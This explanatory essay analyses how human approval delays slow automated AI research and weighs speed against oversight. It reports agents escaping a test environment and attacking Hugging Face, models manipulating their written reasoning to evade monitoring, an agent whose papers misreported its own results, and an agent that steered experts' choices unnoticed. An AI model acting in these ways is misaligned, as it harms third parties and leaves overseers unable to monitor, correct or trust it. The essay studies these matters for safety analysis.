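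The two evaluations are compatible. TasteVal's problems have a score that is hard to cheat, and an auditing agent checked every submission for rule-breaking, while people confirmed whatever it flagged. InnovationEval covers only one invention and compares agents with a published success, a standard most human ideas never meet. It also tested somewhat older models. Agents seem able to choose experiments as well as experts when someone has defined the problem and the measure of success, but they seem much less reliable when they have to judge their own progress.

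Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which people did little of importance except set the direction. The technology news site gentic.news gives figures for what appears to be the same project, a piece of AI safety research. The agents closed 97% of a performance gap over 800 hours of computing, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents had a clear, measurable target, much like a TasteVal score, and the people in charge had chosen it.

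Anthropic has also tried a broader comparison using real research sessions. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice of next step was better than the human's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. In the remaining 36%, the human's choice was at least as good. A researcher who approves every step can add value by spotting those cases, but if they can't tell which ones they are, the approval only adds delay.

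Suppose the researcher in the hypothetical project chooses the question and the measure of success at the start, with one ten-hour wait, and agents choose the other seven experiments. The time spent waiting for choices falls from 80 hours to 10. If the researcher then has to spend two extra hours checking each of those seven results before the next experiment can start, that adds 14 hours. The project still saves 56 hours, and checking is the biggest remaining cause of delay.

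### Delays that companies keep on purpose

A company could let agents make go/no-go decisions before it has good reason to trust them. Agents that train and evaluate their own successors could pass on their faults or hide them. If a person has to approve a training run or a release, an agent with bad goals at least has to get its plan past someone. Similarly, a company accepts the delay of safety testing before a release to find problems while they are still easy to fix.

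Companies have said little about which decisions they will always keep for people. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which ones. Epoch AI's long list of research tasks includes committing large amounts of computing power to a project, but it omits relaxing the monitoring of agents, a decision that could be just as consequential.

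OpenAI deliberately delayed some of its research in the summer of 2026, after a swarm of its agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on. It also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. Other research continued. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the chips that ran reinforcement learning on Astra-class models were testing the new safeguards.

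The two-week pause lasted 336 hours. The loop that tested near-copies of web pages lost 14.5 hours to its researcher's meetings and night off, so 23 such loops would lose about as much time in total. At one loop per working day, that would take less than five weeks. The pause affected many projects at once, but it delayed any single project no more than about a month of ordinary absences would.

A deliberate delay can save time. If a six-hour safety check before every training run prevented one two-week stoppage in every 56 runs, it would break even on time alone, before counting any harm an escaped agent might do to others. This assumes that the check works. A reviewer who approves whatever an agent proposes delays the run without making it safer, and Pistillo and colleagues found no published tests of how well human reviewers catch what automated monitors miss.

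### The dispute over a slower pace

Some leaders of these companies want them to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn reports that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, and that he wants those standards to become mandatory, with outside auditors, governments and international bodies enforcing them.

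Pachocki worries most that people are losing a way to check on AI. Companies look for bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning that models write down. The newest models can manipulate that reasoning, and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. This delay has little to do with how fast people think or how long they sleep, because a safety committee that lacks the evidence to approve a training run can't make up for it by working longer hours.

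Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coordinated slowdown the same month in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that alignment training still needed much more work to keep up with what models can do. About 1,337 people, including senior staff from the major Western labs, had already asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter.

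A slower pace would delay the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* lists economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the possible losses, and criticizes "pacing" as vague enough to cover many different policies. Pachocki sees a case for training much smarter models quickly, to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Pachocki's argument makes sense if other developers will build dangerous systems anyway, but it is much weaker if they would slow down too.

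How far a company falls behind by waiting also depends on what its rivals do. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI capabilities double roughly every four months. At that rate, a rival that keeps working while the company stops for two weeks improves its capabilities by about 8%. If capabilities doubled every two months, the gain would be about 17%. A safety check of fixed length therefore sets a company back further as research speeds up, which is also when an undetected problem could spread furthest. Companies expect an early lead to last once models help build their successors, so they may fear falling even slightly behind.

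These percentages hold only if the waiting company gets nothing done, which wasn't true of OpenAI. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra about a month after its two-week pause, so the pause didn't stop it from competing. A company that stopped for six months, or paused before every new model, would take a much larger risk.

Anthropic argues that companies should slow down together, because if one lab stops by itself, the only result is that another takes the lead. According to The Next Web, it has proposed a way for labs in several countries to slow or pause development and verify that the others have done the same. This would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down, but verification is difficult. For example, a rival that could see only OpenAI's total computing activity would hardly have noticed the August restriction on Astra.

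## How developers shorten or remove the delays

Developers can get people to answer agents' questions sooner, or they can arrange the work so that agents need fewer answers. The mildest methods leave every decision with a person and remove only part of the delay. The most drastic let agents work for days without needing a human decision, which gives people fewer chances to catch mistakes.

### Faster answers

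A good summary shortens the thinking part of turnaround time. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software team at OpenAI whose agents record a video of a fault, fix it, and record a second video of the program working. An engineer can compare two short videos faster than they could read the code and run the program. A research agent could similarly plot two models' scores on one chart, mark how much scores usually vary between runs, and list possible next experiments.

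Saving a few minutes of reading makes little difference to a request that has waited all night, but it helps a lot when requests queue. With five requests an hour, cutting a ten-minute review to eight minutes reduces the average time to complete a request, including the wait, from 60 minutes to 24.

Alerts shorten the time an agent waits for someone who is away, provided that people respond to them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a tool that the engineer Kai Zhou built at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. A small model checked each action an agent proposed, approved the routine ones (about 90%), and sent the sensitive ones to a person on Slack, a workplace messaging app. If every request had gone to Slack, people would probably have muted the alerts within a week.

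A single evening reply can keep a project moving overnight. In the loop that tested near-copies of web pages, the summary was ready at 21:30, and the researcher came in at 9:30 the next morning. Suppose the researcher instead opens a laptop at 22:00 after an alert, and by 22:30 has replied with the next experiment and approved the chips for it. The agent finishes the code by 23:30, the training ends at 7:30, and the next summary is ready at 8:00. The project has then completed most of a second loop before the researcher gets to work. This takes half an hour of the researcher's time every evening. A company that doesn't want to ask for that can pay for shifts instead, which requires a little over four people for each post covered round the clock.

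### Fewer stops

An agent with an exact definition of success has less to ask about. Autoresearch, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, takes this approach almost to its limit. Fortune (2026) describes its main parts as one file the agent may change, one score it tries to improve, and a fixed time limit for each experiment. Karpathy also gives the agent written instructions on what to leave alone and when to stop and report.

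An AI agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, checks the score and tries something else. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 while its owner sleeps. If a person had to choose each experiment, the agent would run one and then wait until morning. Each time the agent continues without stopping to ask, it saves the entire wait for a person's answer.

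The results are useful but modest. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, the agent's improvements cut the time needed to train a model as good as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. One of them fixed an omission that the programmers had missed. VentureBeat reports on a user who ran autoresearch overnight on a small desktop computer, where 26 of 35 experiments failed or crashed. The successful ones mostly made the model simpler. A researcher who had to respond to each of the 26 failures would have lost a day or more, but here each failure took only a few minutes of computing. Fortune mentions critics who saw little new in the method.

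The person has to define success as a score in advance, and the agent will optimise that score even where it no longer matches what the person wanted. For example, a five-minute limit on training favours changes that help early, so the agent will discard a change that helps only after several hours.

An agent can also mistake luck for improvement. Suppose that none of a night's 100 experiments is a real improvement, but each has a 5% chance of looking like one. The agent will report about five false successes. Repeating each apparent success once reduces the expected number of false ones to 0.25. The repeats take about 25 minutes if each experiment lasts five minutes, but about 40 hours of computing if each lasts eight hours.

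People can also write down preferences that don't fit into a score. Lopopolo's team turned its engineers' habits into automatic checks on things like naming and file size, with error messages that give the agent instructions for fixing the problem. A reviewer's complaint about one piece of code can become a rule for all later code. The team also moved its decisions from chat threads into files the agents could read. This took work before it saved any, and Lopopolo writes that early progress was slower than expected because the agents lacked tools and clear instructions.

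### Starting work before the person chooses

An agent waiting for a person to choose between options can start on several of the likely ones instead of guessing one. The person takes just as long to decide, but the agent is more likely to have already started on the chosen option, though it also wastes more computation.

Suppose an agent finishes an experiment at 18:00, and the researcher will choose the next one at 10:00 the following morning. The agent estimates a 50% chance that the researcher will pick experiment A, 25% for B, 15% for C and 10% for something it hasn't thought of. Each experiment takes eight hours on eight chips, or 64 chip-hours. If the agent has already run the chosen experiment overnight, the result is ready at 10:00 instead of 18:00, which saves eight hours.

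| Experiments started | Chance that one is right | Average hours saved | Average chip-hours wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| A | 50% | 4 | 32 |
| A and B | 75% | 6 | 80 |
| A, B and C | 90% | 7.2 | 134 |

Each added experiment saves less time and wastes more computation than the one before. If an experiment uses n chips and has a probability p of being the right one, then:

chip-hours wasted per hour saved = n × (1 − p) / p

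This comes to 8 chip-hours for A, 24 for B and 45 for C. At $2 per chip-hour, the company pays $16, $48 and $91 for each hour it saves. If the company values an hour on this project at $60, the agent should start A and B but not C.

The length of the experiment doesn't appear in the formula, because a longer run saves more time and wastes more computation in the same proportion. This also holds if the researcher answers early and the agent cancels the unwanted runs. The number of chips does affect the cost. With 1,000 chips instead of eight, starting B costs $6,000 for each hour saved, so branching suits small experiments better than large training runs.

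The agent could also plan two steps ahead, since two eight-hour runs fit into the 16-hour night. If it can guess the researcher's second choice equally well, there is a 25% chance that both A and its best guess after A are right, which makes that continuation as good a bet as B. With a third step, the chance falls to 12.5%, so the agent can't usefully guess many steps ahead.

These cost estimates may be too high or too low. Running chips that would otherwise sit idle at night costs little more than the electricity, and the researcher may learn something from an experiment they wouldn't have chosen. But if the chips are fully booked, every extra branch delays somebody else's project. The researcher may also choose B in the morning only because it is finished, even though they would have preferred C if B had not already been run.

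### Review after the fact

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI went further and let agents' work take effect before anyone reviewed it. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, started building an internal software product in August 2025 and had agents write every line. In five months, the agents wrote about a million lines of code in roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a program). Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

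People on the team may review a pull request but don't have to. Other agents comment on it and the agent that wrote it responds, until all the reviewing agents are satisfied. The writing agent often then merges the change itself. If a test fails erratically, the team tends to run it again later instead of holding up the change. A single agent often works on one task for more than six hours while the engineers sleep.

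Under this policy, work no longer has to wait for reviews. Lopopolo argues that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people can look at. He adds that the policy would be irresponsible for a team with less output.

Agents copy the patterns they find in existing code, including the bad ones. For a while the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up, but this wasn't enough to keep up. They then wrote down a set of rules and had agents regularly look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. The team doesn't yet know whether the code will stay coherent over several years, and Lopopolo warns against assuming that the method works elsewhere without a similar investment in tools.

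Whether reviewing changes afterwards suits research depends on how much time a late correction takes. Suppose a blocking review delays each change by two hours, and one change in 20 contains a serious fault that the reviewer would catch. If a fault takes ten hours to repair afterwards, later review adds an average of half an hour of repairs per change but avoids the two-hour wait, saving an hour and a half overall. But if a fault ruins a week-long training run, the average loss is 8.4 hours per change, much longer than the two-hour wait. A company could therefore review the code for small experiments afterwards and keep blocking approvals for large runs. An outside commentary on the OpenAI project, also called *Harness Engineering*, similarly argues that developers should aim to direct human input to where it matters most, not necessarily to eliminate it.

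### Approval by another model

Claude Code used to ask its user before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which another model decides whether to allow these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately. The second model quickly judges riskier actions and checks more carefully any it is inclined to block. A blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue. If the model blocks it three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the agent has to ask a person.

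Auto mode removes the full turnaround time for permissions. This may save little time during the day, since stops in the middle of a request are usually short, but it saves more at night. If an agent asks for permission at 18:05 and its user left at 18:00, the work can wait 16 hours for a decision that takes five seconds.

Most of these decisions were a formality. Users approved 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's March account, and 97% according to its August post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many users had stopped looking at the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. People seem to have much more to contribute when they judge a plan than when they judge a single command, so a company that can ask people for only a few decisions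 should probably ask them about plans.

In Anthropic's early tests, the second model blocked about one in 250 harmless actions. At that rate, the previous section's hypothetical four-week project, with 300 permission requests, would have about one mistaken block, after which the agent would normally retry instead of waiting. The model also let through about one in six of 52 risky actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. The sample is small, but Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

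Few people catch dangerous commands when asked to approve them, to judge by an experiment Anthropic ran. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command (approving it had no effect). The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Fatigue lowered the testers' refusal rate from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a real developer would, and Anthropic sells auto mode. But these caveats would have to account for a gap of about 75 percentage points.

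Anthropic also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Some of the increase may be because keener users adopted it first. For important changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

### Budgets and full delegation

A preset budget lets an agent request chips once instead of many times. A researcher might grant an agent 640 chip-hours for one question, enough for ten of the experiments in the branching example, and let it use them without asking again. In the near-copies loop, a budget would have saved the two hours the agent spent waiting for permission to train.

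The budget limits how much computation the company can lose, but the agent can still use all of it on a bad idea. Suppose each experiment takes 10 hours and each human review delays the work by 12 hours. Each experiment has a 5% chance of the agent taking a useless direction, which it then follows until the next review.

| Experiments between reviews | Average number that are useful | Total hours | Hours per useful experiment |
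|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 22 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 42 | 15.5 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 72 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 112 | 14.7 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 212 | 17.4 |
| 40 | 16.6 | 412 | 24.9 |

The project moves fastest with a review after every six or seven experiments. Reviewing only after every 40 is slower than reviewing each result. If the agent went wrong in only 1% of experiments, the best interval would be about 15 experiments. Better agents can go longer between reviews, but in this example the fastest schedule always includes some reviews.

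Under full delegation, agents also choose the questions, set the budgets and make the go/no-go decisions, so nothing waits for a person. No leading company seems to have delegated this much. *rTaste* (2026) cites a risk assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR looked at agents inside four of these companies and found no evidence that any company relied on them to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

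*rTaste* also gives a reason for caution about putting agents in charge of a compute budget. It had models read a recent paper and propose five cheap experiments, then ran every proposal and compared the results with the models' predictions. The agents were less good at judging their own proposals, a skill they would need to decide which of their ideas should get chips. Having agents work as a research team did not produce measurably better proposals than a single agent did.

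People would also find it harder to supervise such agents. Pistillo and colleagues argue that once agents set the priorities, people may lose sight of which goals the research is pursuing, why, and how. A research agenda is harder to review than code because reviewers have nothing as definite as a specification to compare it with.

### Three long runs

Mathematics shows how far agents can get when people rarely step in. In the second half of 2026, three companies had groups of agents work for days or weeks on proofs that would have taken people years.

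OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in about 88 hours. The company's staff chose the problem and launched the agents, but they couldn't have supervised the work by reading all of it.

In August, Anthropic's agents set out to write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, the proof-checking language. The theorem, which mathematicians had proved in the 1990s, says that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at the company, started the project to see whether Claude could make any progress. Anthropic says Claude worked largely autonomously and finished in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof has no gaps left to fill and rests only on Lean's three standard axioms.

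People were more involved in the longest run. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by Axiom Math, describes how the company produced a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of a large class of symmetries. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce the Lean version, which is 43.1 million lines long. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the team gave the agents an initial blueprint, and credits 31 contributors. The plan divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

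The plan couldn't cover everything, because the agents found that a key step in a published proof from 1986 failed. Axiom worked with two experts in the field, the mathematicians Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, on a way around it, using a new theorem that built on Solomon's work from the 1970s. 虎嗅网 credits the system with both finding the gap and proving the new theorem.

Lean is the main reason these runs needed so few stops. In the Fermat project, Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days, or one every 32 seconds. A person spending one minute to approve each would have needed more than 12 working weeks. Lean checks them automatically at any hour. An agent that makes a logical error finds out without asking anyone, and other agents can safely build on any theorem Lean has accepted. Nobody has to decide whether the project is finished, because the final statement is fixed from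 the start. People can check the wording of that statement before or after the run.

If Claude had needed an answer from someone every evening, and so could work on the Fermat proof only eight hours a day, the proof would have taken 33 days instead of 11.

AI research often has no check as reliable as Lean, which won't accept a false theorem no matter how many times an agent tries. A benchmark score can rise by luck, as it did in InnovationEval's repeated runs, or because an agent has found a way to raise it without improving the model. Checks in AI research are also slow, since testing whether a change helps a large model may take days of training.

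Some parts of AI research can be checked well by automated tests. If an agent rewrites a program to run faster, a test can compare the new version's output and running time with the old version's. Agents can work on tasks like this for days without a person. The same agents might need a person several times a day when studying whether a model has become more honest, because the experiment depends on what "honest" means, and that definition may change as results come in.

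### When approval becomes a rubber stamp

If people approve whatever the agent suggests, a company can lose most of the value of its human turns even if it keeps them all. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial at Anthropic, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026). Fifty practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of working out what causes what) spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code. Their task was to help a fictional farming cooperative decide whether to expand or end its advisory programme for farms.

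The analysts had to make four choices before making a recommendation: how to measure productivity, which statistical comparison to use, which farms to include, and whether to give large farms more weight (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). Each choice had two defensible options. For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent had hidden instructions to argue for it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had to stay honest and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

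The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip had decided which option that was, so without the agent's influence they would have chosen it about half the time. The 86% is what one would expect if 72% of the choices followed the agent and the other 28% ignored it, with half of those matching by chance. When the agent disagreed with an analyst who had already taken a side, the analyst switched in 60% of cases.

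The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect (17 percentage points) that wasn't statistically significant. But in an additional analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the coin flips for the four earlier choices, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. So if an executive reviews only the final recommendation, the agent may have already largely settled it.

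The analysts didn't seem to notice. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Six guessed that the study was about AI's influence, but nobody suspected the coin (Wright, 2026, *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*). So a company can't rely on asking its reviewers whether they are deferring to agents.

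The trial has several limits. It used a single task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 people had started. Most importantly, they told the agent to argue for one side, which ordinary agents aren't told to do. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent wasn't making a mistake. Someone with no strong view may sensibly accept a colleague's suggestion, and the trial can't show whether the analysts were convinced or just went along.

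Even without an assigned side, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs, out of 32 possible combinations. If a hundred research teams ask the same model how to analyse their results, most may make the same questionable choice, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

The agent also improved the analyses. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A company that kept agents away from its researchers to protect their judgement would therefore probably make their research slower and worse.

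Delegating more work to an agent can also make the results worse. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) reports on 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often sacrificed some speed to break the task into pieces and check the agent's work. These findings are compatible with the Anthropic trial, which compared people who had an agent with people who didn't, all of whom knew the methods.

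Expertise helps people see where a model's habits are bad. Lopopolo (2026), in *Aligned to whom?*, writes that as a software expert he has never been happy with how models write software by default. He says this makes him less willing to trust them in accounting or law, where he couldn't tell if their work was bad. A researcher who approves an agent's choice in a neighbouring field is in the same position. Pistillo and colleagues cite an AI company's admission that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

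Some remedies take very little time. KIberblick suggests that people write down which way they lean before they prompt the agent, and ask for the best argument for the other side. In the hypothetical four-week project, ten minutes of independent thought before each of the eight choices of experiment would add 80 minutes to 80 hours of waiting. The researcher was away for most of those hours, and the company can cut that time without hurrying the decision if the researcher replies in the evening or the agent starts a few branches early.

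## What would limit research once people no longer held it up

Without people, the loop that tested near-copies of web pages would take nine and a half hours, eight of them for training. Research could then go much faster only if companies shortened their experiments, ran more of them at once, or learned more from each. Researchers disagree about how much AI research could speed up before it reached these limits.

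### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Eli Lifland compare three imaginary companies. All three have the same total computing, measured in years of use of one H100 chip, but very different amounts of time and staff.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
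| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over all its research. It has no human turns, and its AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so its 50 years pass in one calendar year. SlowCorp is included because few readers can picture what 200,000 very fast researchers could do, but most can imagine a company with a week to do a year's work.

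Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, about five weeks, to match everything SlowCorp achieves. More time and better staff would therefore make NormalCorp at least ten times as fast. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies working time by 50 again, and staff by 50 instead of five, so it should also bring at least a tenfold speed-up. Greenblatt's best guess is a 20-fold speed-up, which would fit a year of algorithmic progress into about two and a half weeks.

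By this argument, anyone who thinks computing would limit AutomatedCorp to, say, twice the normal speed has to explain why losing so much working time would cripple a company when gaining as much would barely help it.

Greenblatt and Lifland concede that there could be reasons. Extra staff help less when a company already has many, so they made SlowCorp's staff only five times smaller than NormalCorp's. That is like counting the first, fivefold increase in staff as 5^0.7, or 3.1, times the labour, and the second, fiftyfold increase as 50^0.3, or 3.2, times. People also need time to get started, so a week may be worth less than a fiftieth of a year. And a company may lose more without its few best researchers than it would gain from having thousands like them.

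Another possible reason is that today's companies have about the right balance of researchers and chips. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water grows far less wheat, but a hundred times as much water as usual hardly helps if the field stays the same size. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because the computing used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and progress has continued throughout.

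A commenter argued that part of SlowCorp's handicap comes from the sudden change in its conditions rather than from slow labour. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and its week is too short for an ordinary large training run. Methods that suit NormalCorp would fail there, but a company that had always worked under such conditions would have developed better ones. AutomatedCorp wouldn't have the same problem, since it has 50 years to adapt. The tenfold figure is therefore probably too high as a measure of what faster labour is worth, though the commenter couldn't say by how much.

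The comparison also leaves out one of the most important limits, which is how fast experiments can run. Taken literally, it would let AutomatedCorp spend five years on a single training run. But those five years would be about five weeks on the calendar, and the company would need 50 times as many chips to finish the run in that time. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this, so they argue about the value of fast thinking without testing whether experiments could keep up.

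### Experiments that take a fixed time

Suppose a company whose research never waits for people has 1,000 chips, and each experiment uses eight of them for eight hours. The company can run 125 experiments at once and 375 a day. But if each experiment depends on the result of the one before, it can run only three a day.

| Change | Experiments a day | Longest chain in a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 375 | 3 |
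| Twice as many agents | 375 | 3 |
| Twice as many chips | 750 | 3 |
| Chips that are twice as fast | 750 | 6 |

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) calls this the serial depth of experiments. A company can buy more chips to run more chains at once, but it needs better technology, such as faster chips, to shorten any one chain. At one experiment per working day, a chain of 130 eight-hour experiments takes six months. If agents replaced people and made every decision instantly, the experiments would run back to back and take 43 days. Research on this question would then go about four times as fast, and making the agents faster would not speed it up further.

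Some evidence on timing comes from agents that already do whole projects alone. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 13 computer science topics and had each agent try each topic three times. The agents chose an idea, ran the experiments, wrote a paper and revised it, with only short written guidelines. On average, a project took 13.0 hours with Claude Code, 6.8 with Codex and 4.1 with Kimi Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three spent most of that time on the experiment stage, so they would have finished less than twice as fast even if they had done everything else instantly.

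The experiment stage included planning and coding as well as waiting for the chips, so waiting alone took a smaller share of the time. Most of these projects also used only one graphics chip or none. A company training large models would probably spend a larger share of its time on runs.

Kimi Code, the fastest agent, also did the worst research. It saved time partly by not running experiments, and in 77% of its papers the reported results or methods didn't match its own files. When Zhang and colleagues moved Codex's machine learning projects to more powerful H100 chips, its average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. They concluded that the agents were held back by poor experiment design rather than a lack of computing power. The agents used models from early 2026, and newer ones choose experiments better, but the result suggests that better chips won't help an agent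 much until it can use them well.

### How much small experiments can show

The obvious way to avoid long experiments is to test ideas on small models first. A company can run such a test in an hour and use the idea in the large model if it works. How far these tests can replace long experiments is probably the most important disagreement about what happens once people are no longer involved in the research.

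In the discussion of the three companies, one commenter argued that the scarce resource is *near-frontier experiments*, which are close in size to the largest training runs. Total computing has grown since AlexNet, but the largest runs have grown too, so companies can't run many more of these experiments than before. If so, the ten-million-fold growth in computing doesn't show that researchers can cope with any balance of labour and chips. The commenter asked whether anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2. Models that small might be too weak to show any sign that the method worked.

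Another commenter pointed out that many published ideas helped small models but did nothing for large ones, or made them worse. This commenter guessed that companies usually test a new algorithm with at least 1% of the computing they will use in the final run. If each test uses 1%, testing 1,000 ideas uses as much computing as ten final runs. If tests using 0.01% are good enough, testing the same 1,000 ideas uses a tenth of the computing of one final run.

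Greenblatt replied that some ideas clearly do carry over from small models to large ones. Researchers first tested transformers, the design behind today's language models, at a much smaller scale. AutomatedCorp could also choose to train a smaller model, using about 10^25 operations, and run many experiments near that size. That model would use perhaps 1,000 times less training computation, which Greenblatt equates to losing a little over four years of progress in algorithms. A company moving 20 times as fast would make that up in about ten weeks.

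That calculation assumes that the company would move 20 times as fast at the smaller scale, which is one of the points the two sides dispute. Whether it would probably depends on the kind of research. A small run can show whether new code trains a model faster, and often whether a filter removes bad data. It is much less informative about abilities that only large models have. The results from TasteVal and autoresearch, which used one chip at a time, are therefore better evidence about research that small runs can test than about research on those abilities.

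### Too little computing

Economists use a simple equation to estimate how much extra labour helps when computing is scarce. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites a version that Greenblatt has proposed:

research speed = labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Labour here means how many times faster researchers get through their work, and both quantities start at 1. With the same amount of computing, researchers must work about 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of research. If they work 50 times as fast, research goes 8.6 times as fast. This equation, called Cobb–Douglas, puts no ceiling on research speed, because enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips.

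The more pessimistic version does have one. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines an equation with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is computing and L is the labour of AI researchers. α sets the weight of each input, and Forethought uses 0.5. ρ describes how easily computing and labour can replace each other. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, which leaves only the term for computing. With computing fixed at 1, the speed can never exceed 0.5^(1/ρ). If ρ is −0.2, the limit is 32 times the original speed, even with unlimited numbers of perfect researchers.

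| ρ | 50 times the labour | A million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 4.9 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 5.8 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 7.1 | 1,000 | none |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, with American manufacturing near −0.4. If AI research resembled manufacturing, it could not go more than about six times as fast without more chips. AutomatedCorp could not then go 20 times as fast, which is Greenblatt's best guess.

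Forethought gives several reasons to expect AI research to be different. The estimates come from industries where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by about a factor of two, and the equation may not hold when labour grows a million-fold. The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers rather than making workers much cleverer or faster. Over longer periods, businesses find new methods that suit whatever they have most of, and fast AI researchers might do so within weeks. Researchers could also improve AI in ways that need few large experiments, such as writing better software around an existing model.

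Its best argument is that the company can run more experiments on the same chips as algorithms improve. When better algorithms halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments with such models. In the example with 1,000 chips, the 375 daily experiments would become 750. Progress in software would therefore loosen the limit that fixed computing is supposed to place on it.

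This helps less if only near-frontier experiments count, because a company would use the savings to train a better model, and the experiments would have to grow with the model. Forethought answers that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. That is good evidence against a very strict limit. But the number of researchers and their funding also grew during that time, which may have hidden some of the effect of having fewer experiments.

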